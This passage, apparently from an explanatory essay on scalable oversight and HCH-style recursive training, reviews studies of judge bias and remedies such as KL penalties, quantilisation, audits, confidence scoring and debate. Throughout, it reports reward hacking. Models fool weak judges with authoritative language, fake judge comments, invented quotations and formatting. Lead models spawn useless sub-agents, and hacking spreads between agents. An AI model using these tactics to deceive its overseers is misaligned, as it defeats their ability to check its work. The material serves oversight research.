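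Their main result is encouraging for approval training. People who had read the books preferred summaries from the largest model after reinforcement learning to summaries from a model of the same size that had only imitated labellers. The raters used in training had read short passages or summaries, yet training for their approval improved the final book summary. The reinforcement learning model had also received more data, which may explain part of its lead. In a fairer test on opening passages, a smaller model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries.

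Reinforcement learning worked less well higher up the tree. The final summaries often read like lists of events. More training at the top should in theory have made them more coherent, but training on the whole tree did no better than training on only the first group of passages and the task that combined them. The last of the large models trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

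Wu and colleagues didn't know why. They had done little tuning of the largest models and couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck. They also found that labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This would be a serious problem for an amplify-and-distill loop, because poor sub-answers would make the parents' ratings less reliable just when training required better ratings. Over-optimisation is another possible explanation. The reward model hadn't become noticeably less accurate at the lower levels, but it might still have failed on the unusual summaries that reinforcement learning produced.

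One clear change in style was that summaries increasingly began with "[X] reflects", where X was a character, when each round of reinforcement learning continued from the previous round's model. The researchers attributed this to a loss of variety in training, and they didn't show that labellers liked the phrase. They avoided the problem by starting each round from a model that had only imitated people, an approach that Wolf and colleagues' later experiments with repeated training also support.

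Length caused less trouble, perhaps because Wu and colleagues had prepared for it. They told labellers to choose the summary that made better use of its length, and they set strict upper limits on length. They found that length had an insignificant effect on quality ratings.

A summary loses details partly because the summarizer hasn't been told which ones will matter. In a small test of 100 questions about books and films, Wu and colleagues could answer 10 correctly from the final summaries. When they included the question in the instructions at every step of the tree, they could answer 29. Hugh asks his copies specific questions, so an HCH tree may lose less detail than the book tree did.

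### Training only the lead model

Many newer systems have a lead model that splits up a task and gives the pieces to sub-models. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed research and public documents on how developers train them. One example is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which can manage up to 100 sub-models. Its lead model's reward was

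r = r(performance) + λ₁ r(parallel) + λ₂ r(finish).

The first term depends on the result of the whole task. The second rewards time actually saved by working in parallel, and the third rewards getting every sub-model to finish. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end only performance counted. Zhang explains that a lead model can otherwise earn a bonus for parallel work by starting sub-models that do nothing useful.

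Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues note in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) that Moonshot trained only the lead model and kept the sub-models fixed. *E³-Orch* (2026) does the same, with a reward that depends on task performance, cost and whether the lead model's plans are well formed and executable.

A fixed sub-model can't learn to write answers that appeal to its parent, the lead model. If the lead model relies on a confident but wrong report and the final answer fails, its reward falls, so training should teach it to rely less on confidence when confidence is misleading. This works only when someone can check the final result. The lead model might earn its reward for complete plans by producing plans that only look thorough, but the reward in *E³-Orch* also counts performance and cost.

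These systems therefore test only the parent's half of the predicted effect. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also use sub-models, but Zhang found no public account of whether either company trains them to work together.

### Training every level

Gandhi and colleagues trained a single model to play every part in the tree. The model could call copies of itself, and those copies could call others. Each copy received the reward

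R = s + λ × (share of its children that succeeded),

where s measures its success at its own task. For the question at the top, s came from comparing the answer with a known correct one or, in a crafting game, from checking what the model had made. The sub-tasks were harder to mark because the model had invented them. In the game, a program could still check them exactly. For questions about long transcripts and for web research, another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each child had succeeded.

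Training on these rewards improved the final answers. The recursive model answered 40% of 50 web-research questions correctly, compared with 24% for a model trained to work alone. On the transcripts, its average score was 0.32, compared with 0.20. In the crafting game, the success rate was 89% when children were rewarded for their own success and 79% when every child received the reward from the top.

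Surface features could influence the judge. For the transcripts, Gandhi and colleagues told the judge, GPT-5-mini, to check that an answer was accurate and to fail any child that hadn't either printed and read the text or passed it to children of its own. A child can print a text without making good use of it, so part of this test measures whether the work looks careful. For web research, the judge had to decide without a reference answer whether a sub-answer was correct. A child that persuaded the judge would earn its reward even if its report led the parent to a wrong conclusion.

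For the transcripts, the parent could benefit too, because λ was 0.4, so a parent with a wrong answer would still earn 0.4 if the judge approved all its children. Gandhi and colleagues report better final answers, but not how often GPT-5-mini approved wrong sub-answers or whether this became more common during training.

One experiment in the crafting game produced a clear case of reward hacking. The bonus depended on the number of successful children instead of the share. With λ at 0.4, ten successful children would be worth 4 points, compared with 1 point for completing the parent's own task. The model learned to launch many copies on easy, unnecessary jobs, and after about 40 rounds its success rate at the real task dropped sharply. Basing the bonus on the share of successful children prevented this.

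The sub-answers in that experiment were correct but useless. A program had checked them, and nobody had fooled a judge. Similarly, if Hugh earned a bonus for every right answer he received, he could collect a thousand bonuses by asking a thousand copies of himself what day it is. Checking sub-answers is therefore not enough to make a tree's rewards safe, because a parent may also have a reason to ask the wrong questions.

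### Parents that mark their children

Lyu and colleagues came closest to training a tree on parents' own judgements. Their recursive model marks its children's work against its own criteria, and a child can earn a good mark even when the whole tree fails. They compared several ways of rewarding children in the crafting game and a cooking game where copies of the model share one kitchen. A program checked whether each whole task had succeeded.

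| What determined the children's reward | Crafting success | Cooking success |
|---|---|---|
| A checking program (crafting) or outside model (cooking) | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| The model's marks, with untrained criteria | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| The model's marks, with trained criteria | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, plus a reward for useful delegation | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Success at the whole task rose, particularly in the cooking game, when it should have fallen if children had mainly learned to collect undeserved marks. But the trained criteria relied on outside checks of which attempts had succeeded.

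In another version, Lyu and colleagues added a reward for criteria that gave different attempts widely spread marks. A wide spread makes criteria look discriminating, but it would be the same if the best and worst attempts swapped marks. Success in the crafting game fell to 65.8%, below every figure in the table for that game.

The researchers also let parents choose between two attempts at each sub-task. In the cooking game, choosing by the model's own marks made almost no difference before training (16.6% success with the choice, 16.8% without it). After training, it raised success from 65.1% to 67.5%. That gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but selection did no visible harm. When a much larger outside model, Kimi K3, made the choice instead, success was 67.3%.

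Lyu and colleagues measured success at the top of the tree but didn't report whether scores for sub-tasks rose faster than the quality of the work. Their experiments used one small model, at most three levels of delegation and only a few hundred training updates, so longer training might have exposed weaknesses that these runs didn't.

### When a lead model prefers bad work

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that reward hacking spread from small models to stronger ones through code, shared memory and written plans. The researchers had first elicited it in the small models during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Lead models sometimes favoured the agents that hacked, even when the lead models didn't hack themselves. Hacked solutions could also survive when a system combined several candidates.

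This is direct evidence that a parent can prefer a child whose work is worse than it looks. It doesn't show that confidence or formatting caused the preference, because the lead model might have relied on test results that made a hacked program look successful. The hacking also began with the reward for coding, not with training on the lead model's approval.

Zhang says that models may pad the messages they send each other to earn more credit when a judge scores those messages. This has appeared in systems where models debate, but Zhang gives no figures for it in a tree. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, which runs to May 2026, only two attach a reward or other training signal to individual messages.

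### The missing measurement

Researchers have seen errors travel up trained trees, parents exploit a badly designed bonus, and lead models favour agents that hack. None of these studies has tested the central prediction, that training children on the approval of parents who can't check them makes wrong sub-answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues observed that effect with single human judges. Nobody has shown whether the effect grows with more levels or rounds, as the compounding calculations suggest it could.

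Training improved the final answers in the web-research, transcript, crafting and cooking tasks, so any inflation of sub-answers was too small to cancel its benefits. This is less reassuring for the questions HCH is meant to answer, because these four kinds of task all had a final result that somebody could check.

A version of the book experiment could test the prediction directly by training the passage summaries on the approval of judges who, like Hugh, never see the passages. Before and after training, other people would check the approved summaries against the text and count the false ones. Researchers could then repeat this one level up, where each summary covers 10 to 13 passages and checking it against the text would take about half an hour at the reading speed of Wu and colleagues' labellers. If approval rose at both levels while the approved summaries became less accurate, that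 would show the predicted effect in a trained tree.

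## Which remedies reduce the pressure, and what do they cost?

Before that experiment is run, designers can limit how closely training follows a parent's approval, or make it harder for a bad answer to win that approval. Here too, most of the evidence comes from studies of single judges.

### Staying close to the original model

Many training methods include a KL penalty, which charges a model for moving away from the model it started as. Training then maximises

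average rating − KL / β,

where β is again how strongly training pursues the rating. If p₀(X) is the original probability of an answer X and p(X) is the new one, the KL divergence is

KL = Σ p(X) × log(p(X) / p₀(X)),

summed over all possible answers.

Suppose that 65% of a model's answers about leases are confident. Raising that share to 75% gives a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the original model, and raising it to 100% gives 0.43. Always giving an answer that the original model gave once in 1,000 times gives 6.9. The KL penalty therefore works well against rare, strange answers that happen to exploit a judge, but poorly against habits that were already common, such as confidence and tidy formatting.

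In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small models on school maths problems with a weak model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answers, but unrestrained models still learned to fool it with stray brackets and made-up formatting tags. The table gives the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

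| Restraint | Trained on the judge's scores | Trained on a program's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty rescued the training that relied on the judge. When training relied on the more reliable program instead, the penalty didn't help this model, and it cut a smaller model's accuracy from 52% to 44%.

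Gradient regularisation did better in every column and added little to the running time. It steers training away from points where a small change in the model would sharply change its reward, on the theory that high rewards at such points tend to be the judge's mistakes. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour wrong answers if the judge overrates a broad range of them. Hugh's preference for confident answers may create this problem, since confidence slightly raises his rating of almost any answer.

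An amplify-and-distill loop can also undo a KL penalty gradually. If each round starts from the previous round's model, the penalty limits only the change made in that round. With β = 10 and Hugh's slight preference for confidence, the share of confident answers would rise from 65% to 75% in one round and to 96% in five. Ackermann and colleagues show that, in theory, i rounds give the same result as one round with a penalty i times weaker. Designers may still want to start each round from the newest model, because doing so improved the summaries in most of Ackermann and colleagues' tests.

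Strengthening a penalty can also lower a model's accuracy. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1% because the penalty kept the model close to the original mix of right and wrong answers among those the checker accepted. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the reward.

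### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another limit, called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. A q-quantiliser ranks the answers an ordinary system might give, then picks at random from the top share q. With q = 10%, Hugh could collect 100 answers, keep the ten he rates highest and pick one of those at random.

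A quantiliser picks at random from the top-rated fraction q of ordinary answers, so no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If ordinary answers do an average hidden harm of k, meaning harm the ratings miss, the quantiliser's answers do at most k/q on average. A maximiser has no such limit, because it might always choose the most harmful answer.

In the earlier blind-spot example, where one answer in 1,000 gets a huge rating but is only average, the result depends on q:

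| Share Hugh draws from (q) | Chance of a blind-spot answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.23 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.72 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.00 |

A moderate q is best here, but Hugh can't find it from his own ratings because they keep rising as q shrinks. Quantilisation has the same weakness as the KL penalty. If 65% of the answers are confident and Hugh ranks those first, everything in his top 10% will be confident.

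The bound is only useful if ordinary answers rarely do serious hidden harm. The post *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people may forget to mention some failures when they write a reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The post also assumes that hidden effects can only be bad. If they could be enormously good or bad, a quantiliser might discard rare answers that do great good, and only plain imitation, where q = 1, would keep a guarantee.

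Quantilisation also takes a lot of computing power, because drawing from the top thousandth means generating roughly 1,000 answers for each one used. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that training a larger model for longer would probably be a better use of that power, and that a quantiliser becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. A commenter on the post was more worried that the ordinary answers might not be safe to begin with.

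Imitation is enough for sub-questions that people can already answer well, such as what clause 2 means. For harder ones, Saunders suggested restricting what a model trained on approval can say, for example to direct quotations from human-written text. Hugh could then read the words of clause 14 with no headings or bullet points. He might still misread them, as Ought's judges did with short quotations, and a quotation cannot show that something is missing from the lease.

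### Security amplification

Christiano thought a KL constraint or quantilisation might help, but he expected that designers would still have to fix the judge's flaws, because a competitive system has to search for highly rated actions while it is in use. Amplification also strengthens whatever searching the people in the tree already do, so the system would still search even if training involved no search.

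*Universality and security amplification* describes a proposed fix for the flaws, called security amplification. An attack here is a message that makes a normally helpful person stop cooperating. If the tree splits every message into pieces too simple to contain an attack, nobody in the tree reads one.

Christiano measured the complexity of a question Q by

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the chance that a person picking questions at random would come up with Q. A sub-question is simpler than the original if it could have come from many different questions. If a question splits into 16 parts, for example, nobody should be able to guess the original from one part with more than a 1 in 32 chance. "What number is in this sentence?" would meet that standard, since it could come from almost any document.

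The simplest questions would have to be safe already. Christiano thought a small team could test 100 million random questions for attacks, and he would be surprised if they found an attack that worked on a careful person. He felt fairly safe relying on that many questions, but unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰.

His method works better against rare, elaborate attacks than against a parent's tendency to favor bold type, which a very simple message can trigger. Very small pieces might still help, because an answer that is just a single number has no room for confident prose.

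The drawback is that splitting up the work loses some abilities. Christiano's example is translation, which gets worse if no translator may see the whole sentence. In the lease example, perhaps nobody would read clauses 2 and 14 together and notice that one changes the other. A commenter pointed out that people passing small messages can carry out any computation, so the whole system could be vulnerable even if each person is safe. Christiano acknowledged that the method removes only the flaws that come from the person, and the trained model may have others.

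### Plain formats and warnings

A simpler fix is to remove surface features from the sub-answers before the parent sees them. In the toy model, Hugh's bias toward confidence matters only because some answers sound more confident than others. If another model rewrites every sub-answer as a notice period and the words that support it, no answer gains an advantage from its style. Soumik recommends putting answers into a common format before judging them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting.

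A standard format can't help a judge who doesn't understand the content. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 student maths solutions that model judges had badly misgraded. After the solutions were rewritten in a standard format with the same reasoning, the judges still badly misgraded 88.9% of them.

If the rewriter drops the doubt about clause 2, it does the same damage as a careless copy of Hugh. Rewriting also removes the information in an honest copy's tone.

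Another option is to leave the answer unchanged and warn the judge. Yin and colleagues tried this with the three models that had done badly when wrong answers came with invented authority. They also asked each judge to review its first verdict for bias. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the right answer.

| Judge | No help | Warned beforehand | Reviewed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
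| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 91% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 83% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 75% | 66% |

After a warning, the judges still chose the wrong answer in 9% to 25% of pairs. Reviewing helped less than a warning because the judge often realised that a citation was fake but decided that it hadn't influenced the verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes when reviewing, compared with 62 after a warning.

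The order reversed for formatting, where reviewing raised all three scores to between 96% and 98% and a warning lowered each slightly. A separate model trained to detect bias did worse than no help in five of nine tests on kinds of bias it hadn't seen in training. Designers therefore need to test each fix on each kind of bias.

Soumik's tests also show that a judge can improve overall and still favor formatted answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. Combining that reasoning with a list of criteria and judging each pair in both orders raised Claude's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5%, but Claude's preference for markdown rose to 0.73. No method reduced the bias for or against length in every model.

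These results are probably optimistic for a parent. Yin and colleagues' judges could often work out which answer was right once they ignored the decoration. Hugh may still be unable to do so after ignoring the bold type, because he hasn't read the lease.

### Scoring stated confidence

Instead of judging tone, Hugh could ask each copy for a percentage and score it once he knows whether the answer was right. The Brier score is

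(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. As *ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains, the score is "proper", meaning that a model gets the best average score by stating what it really believes.

Suppose that a copy answers "two months" and thinks it has a 70% chance of being right. If it says 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it says 95% to impress Hugh, the expected score is about 0.27, and if it claims certainty, 0.30. In general, when the real chance is c, the expected score is

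c(1 − c) + (p − c)²,

so a copy loses the square of any exaggeration.

Used alone, however, the Brier score rewards a copy for choosing questions or answers it can be sure about, including answers it is sure are wrong. A copy that picks one of four possible notice periods at random and honestly reports 25% confidence expects a score of 0.1875, which is better than 0.21. A copy that writes nonsense and reports 0% confidence gets a perfect score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that whenever the stated confidence is below 50%, a wrong answer scores better than a right one.

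*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids this by giving one point for a right answer and then subtracting the Brier score. A copy that honestly reports confidence c then has an expected reward of c², which is 0.49 for the 70% answer and 0 for the nonsense, so it does best by choosing the answer it thinks is most likely to be right. This doesn't hold for every proper score. With a logarithmic score instead, a copy that honestly reports 50% confidence has an expected reward of −0.19, less than the 0 for nonsense.

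The main drawback is that somebody has to find out which answers are right. If Hugh can't, and sets y to 1 whenever he accepts an answer, the model learns to predict whether Hugh will accept it. In the toy model, he accepts the confident one-month answer 55% of the time, so the model gets its best score by giving that answer a probability of 55%, even though the answer is certainly wrong.

### Deciding what to check

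Hugh has limited time for checking, so the more answers he compares, the less time he has for each. Suppose he has enough time to give quality its full weight when he compares ten answers, that this weight shrinks in proportion to his time per answer, and that surface appeal is unrelated to quality. The answer he picks from ten is then 1.09 points better than average. If he spreads the same time over 100 answers, his pick is only 0.25 points better than average. If better answers also tend to look slightly worse (a correlation of −0.1), he gains nothing by choosing among the 100. Checking all 100 as carefully as the ten would raise the gain to 1.77 points but take ten times as long.

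Even that may not make the larger search as safe as the smaller one. In the blind-spot example, going from ten answers to 100 makes it about ten times as likely that a blind-spot answer will win. To offset this, the checks would have to cut the share of such answers from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Keeping the risk constant therefore requires stricter checks on every answer as the number of answers grows.

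Hugh can save time by checking a random few answers in depth and imposing a large fine when he finds a bad one. Let g be the reward for a bad answer that escapes, h the reward for the best honest alternative, F the fine, and p the probability of catching a bad answer. A bad answer earns (1 − p)g − pF on average, so honesty pays better if

F > ((1 − p)g − h) / p.

If the reward is the chance that Hugh accepts an answer he can't check, the confident one-month answer earns 0.55 and the hedged two-month answer earns 0.50. The last column is for a model that can't find the right answer and could only say so, which earns nothing.

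| Chance of catching a bad answer | Fine needed if honesty earns 0.50 | Fine needed if honesty earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 4.95 |
| 1% | 4.45 | 54.45 |
| 0.1% | 49.45 | 549.45 |
| 0 | No fine is enough | No fine is enough |

If the chance of being caught, p, is 10%, losing the reward is enough to deter the model. As p shrinks, the penalty has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/p. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* traces this rule to Jeremy Bentham and applies it to Christiano's plagiarism problem. A judge who can't search a whole library can compare each essay with a few randomly chosen books and punish a match heavily enough that copying lowers the model's expected reward.

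The chance of a fine, p, is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the problem. If audits can't find the problem, p is zero however many answers the judge audits, and the size of the fine doesn't matter. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace a string of digits, and a program checked only the last two. Training raised the program's approval while accuracy fell. A fine from that program couldn't have deterred errors in the other digits. Hugh's audits would catch a wrong notice period, because he could read the lease, but they wouldn't catch a message hidden in a picture of a cat.

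Large penalties also affect models that aren't trying to cheat. A writer who might copy by accident would rather discuss an obscure blog post than Shakespeare, because so many books about Shakespeare could contain matching passages. Saunders also noted that such a writer would prefer work whose faults are hard to detect. A model that answers questions about leases might give vague answers for the same reason.

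Some training methods also compare a model's answers to the same question and reward those that beat the average. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) shows that an audit can have no effect on this training when every answer in the group is a hack, because they all still get the same reward. If all the model's attempts at clause 14 say "one month", catching them doesn't push the model towards "two months".

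### Asking for an explanation

A parent could ask the child to explain how it reached its answer and reward it for informative explanations. But a candid explanation may lower the answer's rating. In the toy model, revealing the definition lowers Hugh's chance of accepting the confident one-month answer by 24 percentage points. Unless the reward for explaining outweighs that loss, the child does better by leaving the definition out.

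In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposed that the judge rate the answer before reading the explanation, so the child would lose nothing by confessing. The child would also earn a second reward for telling the judge something new, and the judge would use what it learned to rate future answers. Hugh would be misled about clause 14 once, but would then know to ask about definitions.

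This only works if each explanation teaches the judge something that applies to other answers. Training would also be harder, because the child can earn the reward for each kind of explanation only once. And a model may learn a misleading trick some time before it learns to explain the trick. Until then, nobody would know anything was wrong.

### Critics and debate

A parent could instead ask another model to find faults in the answer. This critic is rewarded for exposing mistakes, so its training gives it no incentive to protect the answer. A critic of the one-month answer could quote the definition in clause 2, which Hugh could read much faster than the whole lease. In a full debate, the two models can also respond to each other's arguments.

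Debate works only if true claims tend to win, and Hubinger doubted that they always would. A false claim may be easier to defend because it has fewer points to attack or lends itself to better rhetoric. He also thought it would be very hard to know what perfect debaters would do, whereas an ideal HCH tree at least consists of people.

The tests of 2024 gave him some support, since debate had helped mainly by showing judges parts of a hidden text.

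*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that debate also helps judges who can see everything when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks what the critic says. The researchers paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. In the three of five pairings that met both conditions, adding a critic improved the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

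The remedy would use only one of Hugh's ten queries, since a single critique gave almost the whole benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

Debate also helped people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar technologies, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Talking to one model that argued for a single answer made no real difference.

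Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be chance. When copies of one model discussed a case, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern. An HCH tree is made of copies of one person, so it may have the same problem as the single-model panels.

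Very weak judges may do better if the two models cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having the models work through their disagreement step by step. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but did about 3% worse with stronger ones. A large gap in ability remains a problem with either method. In Engels and colleagues' examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the model was 400 Elo points ahead of its first overseer.

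The most relevant test for an amplify-and-distill loop is one that trains the models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used one model both to solve hard maths problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged the solutions without an answer key. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's, so each gained whatever the other lost.

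Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its ratings became less and less accurate.

With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The critic made little difference to the peak, but accuracy then held steady instead of falling. That steadiness matters more for questions with no answer key, where designers can't tell when to stop training.

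The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In early runs its critiques grew longer and longer, and it soon won almost every case. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but a short limit can leave the critic without room to explain a subtle mistake. They think that training with debate will usually teach the players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them.

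With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, but the solver started using bold and capitals too. So the surface features that made Hugh trust the one-month answer could also make him trust a bad criticism of the two-month answer.

Training with a critic also took more steps, and some versions that used fewer resources failed. A critic that didn't train alongside the solver brought no improvement. Showing the judge two solutions and having it pick the better one led to faster reward hacking than showing it one.

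In another experiment that bears on Hubinger's doubt, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic either to say whether a solution was right or to convince the judge of the truth. It learned to do the first accurately but improved only slowly at the second. A model may therefore know that the notice period is two months and still have trouble persuading Hugh.
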